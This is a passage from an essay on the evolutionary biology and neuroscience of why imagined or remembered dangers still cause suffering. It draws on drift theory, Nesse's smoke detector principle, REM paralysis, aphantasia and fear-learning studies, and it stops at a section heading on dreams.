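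In animals with two copies of each gene, the limit is about 1/(2Ne). Ne is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population in which chance would matter as much as it does in the real one. It is usually much smaller than the number of living individuals. Geneticists often put the long-term figure for humans at around 10,000, which makes the limit 5 in 100,000. If a switch had an advantage well below that, whether it spread or disappeared would depend almost entirely on chance.

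Even a new mutation with an advantage above the limit will probably be lost, because it starts in a single individual. J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1927 that a new mutation with a small advantage s has a chance of about 2s of spreading to the whole population. For the full switch, s is 0.0003, so the chance is 0.0006, or about 1 in 1,700. This is still 12 times the chance for a mutation with no effect.

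Below the drift limit, the 2s rule no longer holds, and a fuller formula by Motoo Kimura gives the chance that a mutation takes over. In a population of 10,000, that chance is about 6 in 100,000 for a switch with an advantage of 1 in 100,000, 5 in 100,000 for a mutation that does nothing, and about 4 in 100,000 for one with a disadvantage of 1 in 100,000.

A mutation can have a good chance of eventually succeeding if it keeps recurring, even when each new copy is likely to be lost. If the full switch arose in one newborn every ten generations, the average wait for a successful copy would be about 17,000 generations. That is about 420,000 years at 25 years per generation, and mammals have existed for about 200 million. Bad luck is a better explanation for the switch's absence if the mutation is extremely rare, or if a working switch needs several mutations that do nothing on their own.

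Drift, together with recurrent mutation, also keeps every trait from reaching perfection, according to *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection*, although traits in very large populations may come close. Selection can reliably act on smaller differences in larger populations, and *Wanted* applies this principle to random variation in how organisms develop and function. *Half a Century of Controversy* describes a possible example in the DNA sequences that control when genes are active. These sequences have changed little among rodents, which have relatively large effective populations, but have decayed quickly among primates, whose effective populations are small.

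If drift explains why replay still hurts, mice should mute that hurt better than apes do. Researchers can't yet check this because they have no direct measure of an animal's fear. It is hard to believe that the sleep and attention people lose to unpleasant thoughts reduce the number of children they have by less than one in 20,000. But drift depends on the net advantage of an off switch. A switch that prevented much of this loss could still be subject to drift if its misfires did almost as much harm as it prevented.

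### Ancestry and linked traits

Ancestry can prevent selection from producing a better design, as with the nerve in the giraffe's neck. Gloor (2026), in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, borrows the wild animal welfare researcher Mal Graham's example of the human spine, which humans inherited from ancestors that walked on four legs and which gives many of them back pain. Nesse (2006), in *Darwinian medicine and mental disorders*, lists both constraints on selection and design trade-offs among six reasons why bodies remain vulnerable to disease.

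An off switch might face the same kind of obstacle, because it needs both a signal that an event is only imagined and a gate that blocks fear when the signal arrives. The signal would use energy and change nothing without the gate, and if the signal were missing or unreliable, the gate would sometimes block fear of real predators. If the two parts had to evolve separately for this purpose, selection would tend to remove whichever came first.

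But people already know when they are only imagining something, and they need that knowledge for other reasons, such as to avoid acting on everything they imagine. Only an effective connection between that knowledge and fear seems to be missing. The connection may be hard to evolve, because fear circuits are ancient and much of what people know about their situation depends on newer parts of the brain. Still, it looks like a smaller change than a complete redesign, and anyone who appeals to this difficulty has to explain why the connection would be so hard to evolve.

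Linked traits are a more convincing obstacle. Most genes affect several traits, so a mutation that reduces fear during replay is likely to reduce fear at other times too. Jo Cameron's mutations, for example, seem to have lowered both her pain and her anxiety. In the condition for a switch, a mutation that dulls all fear has a misfire chance close to 1. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* cites epidemiological evidence that people who are not prone to anxiety survive less well in the long run than people of average anxiety, partly because more of them have accidents in early adulthood. This suggests that general fearlessness is dangerous, but it doesn't show what would happen to someone who was fearless only about imagined events.

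A mutation that produces a slightly useful off switch could also disappear because it arose next to a harmful variant on the same chromosome. Offspring would inherit the two together until the chromosome broke and rejoined between them, and selection against the harmful variant could eliminate both before then.

Different systems may also produce different kinds of suffering. Gloor points out that if one system handles threats, turning it down could lead to more injuries and fights, and the added pain could offset the reduction in fear. He adds that selection has little effect on suffering late in life, when an animal has finished reproducing. An elderly widower's rumination may hurt as much as a young man's, but switching it off would do little to increase the number of his descendants, except perhaps by helping him care for his grandchildren.

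### Why most alarms can be false

Nesse's best-known argument explains why a well-designed animal should often feel fear when there is no danger. An impala hears a noise behind a bush. The noise is too loud for a mouse but could come from something less dangerous than a lion. Running away uses energy whether or not a lion is there, while staying costs far more if one is. If running gives complete protection, the impala should run whenever

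p(H) > CD ÷ CH

Here p(H) is the probability that the danger is real, CD is the cost of the defence and CH is the cost of the harm without it. In Nesse's example, the impala uses 300 kcal in a panicked flight and loses an average of 300,000 kcal in an attack. It should therefore run if the chance of a predator is greater than 1 in 1,000. Out of 1,000 flights from noises at that threshold, 999 would be false alarms. Nesse and George Williams called this the smoke detector principle, because people put up with a detector that reacts to burnt toast so that it will also react to a fire.

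Louder noises are more likely to come from predators, so the overall share of false alarms is smaller. Nesse calculated this share for an invented case in which one noise in ten came from a predator, a predator did 1,000 times as much harm as running did, and the loudness of predator noises overlapped considerably with that of other noises. In this case, 89% of flights were false alarms. When he doubled the difference in average loudness between the two kinds of noise, the share fell to 65%.

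The principle explains a good deal of unnecessary suffering, since pain that began only when an injury was certain would sometimes come too late. According to *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders*, the fact that people can so often take painkillers safely suggests that much pain is stronger or longer than it needs to be.

In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) restricts the principle to cases where the presence of danger is uncertain, and adds that better information allows fewer false alarms without any loss of safety. Unlike someone who hears a noise in the bushes, the woman on the sofa has excellent information. There is practically no chance that a drill will touch her on Sunday evening, so the principle favours no response, however terrible the drilling would be.

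Nettle and Bateson (2012) describe emotions as mechanisms that detect a certain kind of situation and produce changes useful for dealing with it. On this account, the woman's fear about Tuesday can be defended as a correct alarm if she can still reduce the harm. But in Nesse's formula, CH must be the harm that the defence prevents. Once she has made her arrangements, that is almost nothing, so even a slightly burdensome response isn't worthwhile.

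The smoke detector principle also applies to the off switch itself. A switch has to distinguish real events from imagined ones, and muting the fear of a real predator is a far worse mistake than leaving an imagined one frightening. Using the impala figures, a switch should mute fear only when the chance of real danger is below 1 in 1,000. A man who is 99% sure that he is only imagining a burglar should therefore stay afraid. This could explain fear in someone who is half asleep, or who hears a floorboard creak while thinking about burglars, but it doesn't explain dread in someone who is wide awake and knows that nothing is happening.

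Experience also changes the threshold. An animal that repeatedly meets a warning sign without harm usually becomes less afraid of it, and Nesse notes that people lose simple phobias after facing what they fear for many minutes or hours, though not after brief exposures. Panic attacks can have the opposite effect, because people react to an attack as if they had met a real danger, which makes them more cautious and more likely to have another. Replay should reduce fear if the brain registers that nothing bad followed the thought of the drill, but increase it if the brain counts each frightening thought as another encounter with danger. In the second case, frequent worry might persist for the same reason as panic disorder, even in a system that usually works well.

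### Whether selection should economise on suffering

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng started from the opposite assumption, that feelings use too many resources to persist without a function. *Towards Welfare Biology* (Ng, 1995) takes it as an axiom that major mechanisms, even harmless ones, disappear over evolutionary time unless they contribute to survival or reproduction. The human brain makes up 2–3% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, and Ng thought that both enjoyment and suffering must require energy and tissue. In his view, this is why people feel neutral most of the time.

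The argument would be strong if useless suffering came from a separate organ that took energy to maintain. Cave fish have lost their eyes partly because eyes use a lot of energy and many different mutations can stop them from developing. The suffering in replay may be harder to lose. If it comes from circuits that also respond to real harm, an animal can't lose it without losing that response too, unless it evolves an additional mechanism to separate them. Ng allowed for minor by-products and for clumsy designs such as the panda's thumb.

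Ng also modelled how selection would divide a limited budget between enjoyment and suffering. For each animal that reproduces, n others fail. The successful animal feels an amount of enjoyment E, which costs C_E to produce, and each failure feels an amount of suffering S, which costs C_S. Each extra unit of cost produces less additional feeling than the one before. Selection makes the contrast between success and failure, E + S, as large as it can while keeping C_E + nC_S fixed. At the best division,

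n × (extra enjoyment per unit of cost) = extra suffering per unit of cost

The n appears because raising the suffering of every failure by one step imposes the burden of that step n times, so each added burden has to produce n times as much feeling. With diminishing returns, it does so only when suffering is low, so each failure should hurt less when failure is more common.

Ng concluded that total suffering in nature would still exceed total enjoyment. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found that this conclusion rested on a mistake. The outcome depends on how quickly the returns diminish. With two failures for every success, three possible curves give three different answers:

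| Feeling produced by a cost of C | Suffering of each failure | Total suffering |
|---|---|---|
| C^(1/4) | 0.79 × E | 1.59 × E |
| C^(1/2) | 0.5 × E | E |
| C^(3/4) | 0.125 × E | 0.25 × E |

Nobody knows which curve, if any, describes real animals, so we can't use the model to tell whether suffering outweighs enjoyment. But the correction leaves the trade-off between frequency and intensity in place, and we can apply that trade-off to replay by substituting a painful event for the success and ten replays of it for the failures. If the feeling takes the same resources to produce in both cases, then under the middle curve each replay would be a tenth as intense as the event. Remembered pain is indeed usually weaker than real pain, though that could be because memories are faint.

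Groff warned in a blog post, *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer?* (2019), that both models are probably deeply flawed, partly because they leave out how earlier evolution limits later changes. Gloor accepts that economising might affect feelings whose function is to teach an animal about particular events, such as injuries. But he argues that hunger has to continue until the animal eats, however often it is hungry, and that anxiety in a prey animal has to continue while predators might be near. If worry exists to keep people alert, selection would not reduce it merely because it is frequent, whereas worry that exists to teach them something should fade once they have learned it.

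He also compares mayflies with sea turtles. An adult mayfly lives for a day or two and gains little from learning to protect its legs. Most baby turtles soon die, but a survivor may need its limbs for 50 to 80 years, so selection favours turtles that can feel pain from the start. The turtles that a bird is about to eat can feel pain too, although it doesn't help them. Replay could be similar. If fear improves the outcome of one imagined danger in a hundred, and the brain can't predict which one, selection may keep the fear in all hundred.

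The economising argument also depends on the assumption that feelings use a lot of energy. In an essay on sentience, Alonso and Schuck-Paim distinguish the energy used for thinking from the energy used for feeling. They cite research suggesting that basic feelings depend mainly on compact circuits deep in the brain, which may use only a small part of the brain's energy in large animals. In a very small animal, the same circuits could use a much larger share.

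The feeling might need very little energy, as a rough calculation shows. An adult at rest uses around 1,500 kcal a day, about 300 of it in the brain. If two hours of dread increased the brain's consumption by 1%, the woman would use an extra 0.25 kcal, less than a tenth of the energy in a peanut. The 1% is invented, but even a 10% increase would use only about half a peanut's energy.

The effects on the rest of the body are probably a greater burden. Alonso and Schuck-Paim argue that prolonged intense feelings involve hormones, the heart and the immune system, and can interfere with feeding and reproduction. They also suggest that extreme intensity may be unnecessary, because an animal could distinguish small harms from large ones through finer gradations of feeling that stop short of agony. For replay, this suggests that selection would most strongly favour shortening or weakening long spells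 of distress. A brief pang when the woman remembers her appointment may do too little harm for selection to remove it.

### What nobody has measured

Researchers have no estimate of how much felt replay reduced the number of offspring our ancestors had, or how much it helped them learn and motivated them. They also don't know what resources the body would need to build an off switch, how often the switch would misfire or how much harm a misfire would do. Groff and Ng can't say whether the main disadvantage of suffering is the chemicals it requires, the energy it uses, the distraction it causes or its side effects. Nesse looked for data on how well real defence systems can tell danger from noise and found none, and his figures of 300 kcal and 300,000 kcal are also only illustrations.

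Measuring the net advantage directly would be almost impossible. Suppose researchers could find people who had the full switch and compare their numbers of children with everyone else's. If the average is two children, a relative advantage of 0.0003 amounts to 0.0006 children per person. With a standard deviation of 1.4, they would need about 44 million people in each group for that difference to be twice its standard error. They would also be measuring the advantage in modern societies, where a person who ignores a real danger may have a hospital nearby.

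Looking at existing brains is a more practical test. If they already mute some effects of replay while leaving others intact, then at least those switches could evolve and didn't misfire often enough for selection to remove them.

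## Partial off switches that brains already have

An animal that reacted to every imagined predator as if it were real could hardly plan anything. Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025) argue in *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness* that early mammals faced this problem and must have evolved a kind of off switch that solved it.

In their account, the first animals with brains only reacted, so a harmful stimulus immediately produced a response such as recoiling. About 200 million years ago, mammals developed a neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain, and could simulate the results of different actions before choosing one. The simulations used the same circuits that processed real stimuli, which could still set off the old reactions.

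Sritriratanarak and Garcia describe this in a formal model. An animal senses its surroundings, infers the state of the world and works out where each possible action would lead. It then imagines itself in each of those situations, perceiving what it would perceive there, and works out where the next actions would lead. It scores the imagined futures and takes the action that leads to the best one. With two possible actions at each step, an animal that looks two steps ahead has to imagine six situations, and one that looks ten steps ahead, 2,046. If one in a hundred of those 2,046 contained a predator, the animal would imagine about 20 predators every time it made a decision.

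A real predator makes the heart race and starts an escape. If an imagined predator did the same, thinking would change the animal's body, and a sudden recoil could make it fall off a branch. In the model, the reasoning process therefore controls a switch that stops or weakens these automatic reactions while the animal is imagining. Sritriratanarak and Garcia suggest that the brain does this by tagging each thing it represents as able or unable to set off a reaction. To use such tags, the animal must distinguish what is happening now from what it remembers or imagines, an ability they call experiential awareness.

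This is an argument about what evolution must have done, and no experiment tests it. It covers movement and bodily stress, but leaves open whether the switch affects feelings. Sritriratanarak and Garcia also write that people notice no such conflict in their own reasoning, which they take as a sign that the switch works very well. But the woman with the dentist's appointment can lie on her sofa with a pounding heart, so her brain has at most part of the switch.

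Sritriratanarak and Garcia conclude that machines don't need experiential awareness, because an engineer can build a planner with no automatic reactions to suppress. This conclusion depends on their definition. A machine that plans must still distinguish its present situation from the others it represents, because it has to act in the present one. If experiential awareness is only this ability, machines that plan need it too. If it means consciously feeling that one is here now, machines may not need it, but the argument doesn't show that animals do, because Sritriratanarak and Garcia allow an animal's knowledge of what is real to be subconscious.

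The argument suggests that natural selection would mute movement during replay most thoroughly, arousal less and feeling least. An animal that bolts from an imagined predator could die, whereas one whose heart races for a minute only uses some energy. A feeling that changed nothing else would not affect the animal's number of offspring at all.

### Movement

People can imagine clenching a fist without moving their hand, but their motor system is still active. A magnetic pulse over the motor cortex makes the hand twitch more strongly while they imagine the movement than while they rest. The brain seems to prepare the movement without carrying it out.

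The muting is much clearer in rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, when people have many of their most vivid dreams. The brainstem then paralyses most of the body's muscles, but not the diaphragm or the muscles that move the eyes. In 1965 Michel Jouvet and François Delorme abolished this paralysis in cats by damaging a small region of the brainstem. During REM sleep, the cats raised their heads, walked about and seemed to attack things that weren't there, while ignoring what was in front of them.

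Some people lose the paralysis too. Carlos Schenck, Mark Mahowald and colleagues described this condition, REM sleep behaviour disorder, in 1986. Patients punch, kick and jump out of bed while they dream, and often injure themselves or the person beside them. These injuries show how useful the paralysis is, but the disorder usually begins after the age of 50, so it doesn't show how strongly selection has acted on the paralysis.

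The sleeping brain still sends out commands to move, but the switch inhibits the motor neurons that would pass them to the muscles. It doesn't affect whatever produced the commands, so a dreamer can be terrified as she dreams of running from a murderer while her legs stay still.

This switch is also easy to trigger at the right time, because the brainstem only has to detect REM sleep, not identify which of the animal's perceptions are imaginary. A sleeping animal is already largely cut off from its surroundings, so it loses little if the switch blocks nearly all its movements. The woman on the sofa would need a more selective mechanism, because she may have to catch a falling glass while thinking about the drill.

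Even so, the switch sometimes fails. In sleep paralysis, people wake up and can't move for seconds or minutes, which many find terrifying. In 2011, Brian Sharpless and Jacques Barber combined 35 studies and estimated that about 8% of people had experienced this at least once.

### Arousal and instinctive fear

The locus coeruleus, a small group of cells in the brainstem, also nearly stops firing during REM sleep. It supplies most of the brain's noradrenaline, a transmitter that increases alertness and helps the brain respond to stress.

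Matthew Walker and Els van der Helm proposed in 2009 that REM sleep is a form of overnight therapy. They suggested that the brain reactivates upsetting memories while noradrenaline is low, so it can strengthen the memory of what happened while weakening the emotional reaction. After several nights, a person should remember the event just as well but find it less upsetting. If Walker and van der Helm are right, the brain already replays some memories with part of its stress response reduced.

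Tests of the theory have had mixed results. In 2011 van der Helm, Walker and colleagues showed people the same emotional pictures twice, 12 hours apart. People who slept in between rated the pictures as less intense the second time, and their amygdala, which helps the brain respond to threats, reacted less. Those who stayed awake showed no such decrease. But in 2012 Bengi Baran and colleagues reported that unpleasant pictures lost more of their effect in people who stayed awake than in people who slept, so sleep may have preserved the reaction.

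The quality of REM sleep may explain some of this disagreement. Rick Wassing and colleagues (2019) embarrassed people by playing them recordings of their own out-of-tune singing. The amygdala's response decreased more overnight in people whose REM sleep was undisturbed than in people whose REM sleep was restless. Low noradrenaline doesn't make REM sleep calm, since heart rate and breathing become irregular and some dreams are frightening.

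Animals can also learn to suppress an instinctive reaction while they are awake. When a dark disc expands overhead, a mouse runs for shelter as if a bird were diving at it. Sara Mederos, Sonja Hofer and colleagues reported in 2025 that mice can learn to stop running if the disc repeatedly appears without harming them. To learn this, the mice needed certain visual areas of the cortex, which send signals to a deeper region called the ventral lateral geniculate nucleus. They no longer needed those cortical areas after learning, because the deeper region had changed.

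That region inhibits escape. Fratzl, Koltchev and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior*, found that its signals to the midbrain were weak just before mice fled. Stimulating the region stopped the mice from fleeing the threat, and suppressing it made them flee more readily.

In mice, signals from the cortex help an older brain region learn to suppress escape. This weakens the suggestion that a connection of roughly this kind, from the newer parts of the brain to the ancient fear circuits, was too hard to evolve.

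Experience can also bring back a fear that mice have learned to suppress. *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses* reports that mice stayed unafraid of the expanding shadow for a long time after repeated harmless exposures, but quickly began to react again when the shadow came with an electric shock. Responses in two midbrain areas didn't recover along with the behaviour, so the renewed fear may have depended on a different pathway from the original instinct. Losing a fear is less dangerous if a bad experience can restore it, provided that the animal survives the experience.

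These mice were reacting to something they could see, not to something they remembered or imagined. The experiments show that a brain can learn to suppress a defensive reaction, but the mice may still have felt afraid when they stayed where they were.

### Telling imagined events from real ones

An off switch for waking replay would work only if the brain could tell whether an event is imaginary. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, explain why this is difficult. The brain could avoid confusing imagination with reality by imagining things in a separate system, but that system would have to duplicate everything the brain has learned about how things look, move and taste. Copying only the imagined scene wouldn't be enough. A photograph of a video game shows the current state of play, but not the rules needed to work out what happens next.

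Using the perceptual system for both perceiving and imagining is more efficient than having a separate system for each, but the brain must then work out whether activity in that system comes from the world or from imagination. Imagined scenes usually contain less detail than real ones, but detail isn't a reliable sign of reality because people sometimes need to imagine it, for example to avoid foods that resemble one that made them ill. Effort isn't a reliable sign of imagination either, because people make a similar effort when they direct their attention to real things, and some images come to mind without any effort.

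Dijkstra and colleagues conclude that the brain has to weigh several imperfect signs to recognise imagination. This conflicts with Sritriratanarak and Garcia's assumption that a simple tag would be enough. It is also a problem for an off switch. If the brain relies partly on effort as a sign, that sign will be missing in many of the cases where the switch would be most useful, because worries and bad memories often come to mind without effort.

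The brain can fail to tell imagined images from real ones. In *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, Dijkstra and Fleming (2023) gave each volunteer only one critical trial, so that nobody could learn beforehand that real images might appear. They found that imagined and perceived signals mix, and that people judge the combined signal to be real if it is strong enough.

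In 2025 Dijkstra, Thomas von Rein and others looked for this process in the brain. They scanned 26 people who were searching for a faint pattern in a noisy image while imagining either the same pattern or a different one. When people vividly imagined the pattern they were looking for, they were more likely to report seeing it, even when it wasn't there. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual region on the underside of the brain, predicted whether they would judge the pattern to be real. Areas towards the front of the brain seemed to turn the strength of this activity into a yes-or-no judgment.

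People don't seem to notice these mistakes. *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* describes two experiments in which volunteers who wrongly reported a pattern because they were imagining it were no less confident as a result. In one experiment, imagining the pattern made them more confident that they had seen it.

People who imagine a dental visit at home know they aren't at the dentist's, and the errors in these experiments occurred with barely visible patterns. But an animal's first sign of a predator may also be faint, such as a dim shape or a rustle in the dark. If the brain treats weak signals as imaginary, a switch that muted fear of everything imaginary would be most likely to misfire when a predator is hard to see. As the earlier calculation showed, the harm from even very rare misfires can outweigh the benefit of a switch.

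Knowing that something is imaginary also doesn't stop people from learning to fear it. *Fear in the Theater of the Mind* describes three experiments on fear conditioning, in which people learn to fear a harmless object because something unpleasant comes with it. Participants learned to fear objects they only imagined, as measured by their own reports and how much they sweated, and the fear carried over to the same objects when they saw them. If their brains tagged the imagined objects as imaginary, the tag didn't prevent either response.

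### Thinking about danger without picturing it

People with aphantasia can't form mental pictures, or can form only very faint ones. *The diversity of consciousness* (Monzel, Digard and Zeman, 2026) puts the prevalence of aphantasia at around 3–5%. A complete absence of visual imagery is rarer, at about 0.7% in one survey. Because people with aphantasia can still think about the past and future, studying them could show how much of the fear in felt replay depends on picturing the event.

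In *The critical role of mental imagery in human emotion*, Wicken, Keogh and Pearson (2021) measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, while people with and without aphantasia read frightening stories. One story began with the reader swimming at a beach and gradually suggested that a shark was near. Skin conductance rose in people who could picture the scenes but stayed flat in those with aphantasia. Both groups responded similarly to frightening photographs, so the weak response of people with aphantasia to the stories probably came from the missing mental images. Monzel, Digard and Zeman report that a later experiment found the same pattern with material that evokes sympathy.

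This looks like a natural off switch for arousal during replay, although skin conductance measures sweating, not how afraid the readers felt. A later experiment measured both and found a different pattern.

In *Propositional Thought Is Sufficient for Imaginal Extinction*, Monzel, Agren and colleagues (2025) showed 105 people pictures of a Christmas bauble and a banana box, and paired one of the two with electric shocks. The participants then repeatedly imagined both objects without shocks. One group had aphantasia, meaning little or no mental imagery. The other two had normal imagery, but one of them had to stare at a bright screen, which was supposed to disrupt their mental pictures. Skin responses to the feared object decreased in all three groups, with no reliable difference between them. People with aphantasia could evidently unlearn the fear just by thinking about the object. They also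 reported about half as much fear as the others over the whole experiment.

| Group | Average reported fear | Average expectation of a shock |
|---|---|---|
| Aphantasia | 13.8 | 47.0 |
| Normal imagery, bright screen | 26.0 | 49.7 |
| Normal imagery, eyes closed | 30.0 | 58.7 |

The two groups in the first two rows expected shocks to almost the same extent, but those with aphantasia reported much less fear. This is close to an ideal test of whether a feeling is useful. If the felt fear were necessary for this kind of learning, the people who felt half as much should have learned less well, but the experiment found no clear sign of that.

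This evidence is tentative because the researchers hadn't planned the comparison of reported fear as a test of their main hypothesis. They also relaxed their rules for excluding participants because too few people with aphantasia would have qualified under the original ones. Only 60% of the people with aphantasia met the original criterion for having learned the fear, compared with 78% of the others. That difference could be due to chance, but it could also mean that less fear does come with weaker learning.

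People with aphantasia also reported less fear throughout, including while they were looking at the objects and receiving real shocks, so whatever reduced their fear was not an off switch for replay. Monzel and colleagues suggest that bodily arousal and emotional experience may be less closely connected in these people, as they seem to be in people with alexithymia, who have difficulty identifying their own emotions. If so, some participants may have felt more fear than they recognised or reported.

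It is unclear why the lack of imagery reduced arousal in one experiment and not in the other. A reader may have to picture the shark before the story becomes frightening, whereas someone who has just received shocks paired with a bauble may react to just thinking about it. If so, a lack of imagery would protect people from some imagined dangers but not from reminders of things that have already hurt them.

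Aphantasia doesn't protect people from the effects of trauma in general. In the survey reported in *A cognitive profile of multi-sensory imagery, memory and dreaming in aphantasia*, people with aphantasia had slightly fewer intrusive memories of stressful events, but slightly more negative changes in thinking and mood. Their total trauma symptom scores and their reported arousal when remembering the events were about the same as other people's.

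Lacking imagery may also have disadvantages. According to *The diversity of consciousness*, people with aphantasia give less detailed, though no less accurate, accounts of their own past. Many report poor memory for events and difficulty recognising faces, and in experiments they search more slowly for objects in a scene. However, most of these differences have appeared only in laboratory tests, and many people with aphantasia report no difficulties in daily life.

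### Memories that stop hurting

Bad memories usually hurt less as time passes, and the feelings they bring up fade faster than those brought up by good memories. In 1997 W. Richard Walker, Rodney Vogl and Charles Thompson had people reread diary entries they had written months or years earlier. Feelings about unpleasant events had weakened more than feelings about pleasant ones. In 2015 Timothy Ritchie and colleagues found the same tendency, known as the fading affect bias, in samples from several cultures.

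People can know that a party was humiliating without still feeling humiliated when they think about it. In such cases, the brain seems to keep much of its evaluation of the event while the feeling fades. Shrinking prediction errors could explain part of the fading, but errors about good events should shrink in the same way, so something else must make bad feelings fade faster than good ones.

The psychologist Shelley Taylor suggested in 1991 that bad events first mobilise a person's body and mind more strongly than good ones do, and that people then work to minimise the damage. On this view, the distress lasts while the person may still be able to do something about the event, then weakens. A switch that depends on elapsed time would also be fairly safe, since the brain wouldn't have to judge whether a scene is real. But it can't relieve a fresh humiliation or dread of a future event. The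 bias is also weaker in people with low mood, who are probably the most troubled by their memories.

Researchers have tried to produce a similar change with a drug. When an animal recalls something, the memory can become unstable for a few hours until the brain stores it again, a process called reconsolidation. In 2000 Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux reminded rats of a tone they had learned to fear, then injected the amygdala with a drug that stops cells from making new proteins. The rats later showed much less fear of the tone, presumably because their brains could not store the memory again.

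Merel Kindt, Marieke Soeter and Bram Vervliet tried something similar in people in 2009 with propranolol, which blocks some of the effects of noradrenaline. Volunteers learned to expect a shock after seeing a picture of a spider. They later took the drug before the researchers reminded them of the picture. A day later, the picture no longer made them startle more strongly at a loud noise, although they still expected the shock as much as before. The treatment seemed to remove a defensive reaction but not the knowledge of danger.

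The result has been hard to repeat. Marieke Bos, Tom Beckers and Kindt herself found no such effect in 2014. In 2019, Anastasia Chalkia and colleagues found that propranolol reduced the reaction only temporarily, which suggests that the drug left the memory unchanged.

Studies of traumatised patients have been equally inconsistent. Alain Brunet and colleagues reported in 2008 that patients who took propranolol after describing their trauma had weaker bodily reactions a week later, when they listened to an account of it. But in 2015 Roger Pitman, who had worked on that study, and other colleagues published three more studies and found no such benefit. In a larger trial that Brunet and colleagues published in 2018, propranolol reduced patients' symptoms more than a placebo did.

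Even a reliable effect would be hard to interpret. Kindt's main results concern the startle reflex and people's expectation of a shock, and neither measures how frightened people felt. Propranolol also slows the heart, and a person whose heart isn't racing may infer that she isn't very afraid.

### Reducing fear without conscious exposure

In exposure therapy, patients face or imagine what they fear until they become less afraid, which can be very unpleasant. *Fear reduction without fear through reinforcement of neural activity* (Koizumi, Amano and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people could become less afraid of something without thinking about it.

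They first trained a computer program to distinguish the activity that red and green stripes produced in the visual cortex. Then they gave 17 volunteers electric shocks with both patterns, until both patterns made them sweat. Over the next three days, the volunteers lay in the scanner looking at grey stripes and used any mental method they liked to try to make a disc on a screen grow. The bigger the disc, the more money they earned. Nobody told them that the disc grew when the activity in their visual cortex resembled the response to one of the two colours.

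The program's estimated probability that the activity matched the chosen colour averaged about 50% (chance) on the first day, 59% on the second and 57% on the third. The volunteers didn't report using any method that involved colours or stripes, and afterwards they couldn't reliably guess which colour the researchers had chosen. They reported no fear during the training and didn't sweat more when their brain activity matched the feared pattern more closely.

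On the fifth day, the researchers gave the volunteers a few shocks to revive the fear and showed them both colours again. The volunteers sweated less at the colour they had unknowingly trained on than at the other one, and their amygdalas responded to it less. Rewarding a pattern of brain activity they were unaware of had apparently weakened their physical fear response to that colour.

The most important result for felt replay is that the volunteers seem to have learned without suffering. Their brains reactivated part of a feared experience, and their later reactions changed even though they hadn't been afraid during the reactivation. But the training probably reactivated only what the stripes looked like, not how bad the shocks were. The volunteers also became less afraid of something, whereas the woman on the sofa is supposed to learn that something is bad. An animal might need to feel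 afraid to learn about a danger, but not to unlearn it.

Koizumi and colleagues' main results also don't show whether the volunteers felt less afraid at the end. The researchers asked about fear during the training but relied on sweating and brain activity in the final test. Members of the same research group later used a similar method on people's existing fears of animals. Sweating and amygdala activity decreased again, but people's ratings of their own fear did not.

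The body can react to a threat that a person hasn't consciously noticed, so its reactions can change without any change in feeling. *Systematic Review of Studies on Subliminal Exposure to Phobic Stimuli* treats bodily responses and conscious fear as separate outcomes. It describes experiments in which people with phobias see a picture of what they fear so briefly that they shouldn't be aware of it. In some of these experiments the body still reacted to the picture, although researchers disagree about whether such pictures always go unnoticed.

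### From partial switches to a full one

Brains can evidently evolve ways to suppress one effect of a signal while keeping others. Anyone who argues that no off switch for suffering could have evolved must therefore explain why feeling differs in this respect from movement or instinctive escape.

Switching off feelings might differ from blocking movement because of where the switch would have to act. Commands to move leave the brain through motor neurons, so the brainstem can block them at this last step without disturbing earlier processing. Researchers know of no comparable exit for feelings. If a bad feeling is simply an evaluation broadcast to other systems in the brain, blocking it would also deprive those systems of information they may need. If the feeling is instead a separate result of the evaluation, a switch could in principle remove only the feeling.

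Reducing arousal doesn't show which of these is correct. Koizumi's method lowered the body's reactions without any demonstrated change in felt fear. People with aphantasia reported less fear of the shocks, although their bodies reacted about as strongly as other people's. Since bodily reactions and felt fear can apparently change independently, an animal that could safely do without a racing heart might still need the feeling, or it might need the racing heart but not the feeling.

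A 2020 survey by Adam Zeman and colleagues suggested that aphantasia runs in families, so selection may have had heritable differences to act on. If aphantasia reduces the fear that imagined dangers cause and has no serious disadvantages, we might expect it to be common, but at most about one person in twenty has it. Perhaps the reduction in fear was too small to matter, or perhaps our ancestors needed mental pictures to find their way and remember faces. Researchers could begin to distinguish between these possibilities by comparing how many accidents, medical check-ups and children people with and without aphantasia have.

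## Nightmares as a test of the rival explanations

People who imagine a danger while awake usually know that it isn't happening, but dreamers usually don't. A man who dreams that a dog is chasing him may be terrified, but he is lying in bed with his muscles paralysed, so if his fear is useful, the benefit must come later, when he is awake. If selection favoured frightening dreams because they teach, the dreams should concentrate on dangers that people can avoid, and people who have them should become better at avoiding those dangers. If frightening dreams are by-products of sleep, they may reflect whatever is on people's minds, and losing them should do no harm.

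### The theory that dreams rehearse threats

Revonsuo (2000), in *The reinterpretation of dreams*, proposed that dreaming evolved to simulate dangerous events, so that people could practise noticing and avoiding them without getting hurt. His threat simulation theory makes four main claims:

1. Dreams contain more threats than waking life does, and most of these threats are realistic and aimed at the dreamer or people close to the dreamer.
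2. Real threats activate the system. The sleeping brain selects the memories with the strongest negative charge and builds dreams from them.
3. Rehearsing threats in dreams makes people better at recognising and avoiding real ones, even if they forget the dreams.
4. Our ancestors' lives were short and dangerous, so those who rehearsed in this way left more offspring.

Valli (2008) points out in *Threat Simulation* that patients with amnesia can improve at a skill through practice they don't remember, so the third claim could hold even though people forget most of their dreams. This doctoral thesis, which Revonsuo supervised, brings together most of the early tests of his theory.

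None of the four claims requires the fear itself to be useful. Fear during the original event might mark a memory for rehearsal, and fear during the dream might make the practice more realistic. But a dreamer might also learn from running away even if the fear contributed nothing. The theory could therefore be right about dreamed threats even if dreamed fear is a by-product.

### Dreams as accidents and dreams as noise

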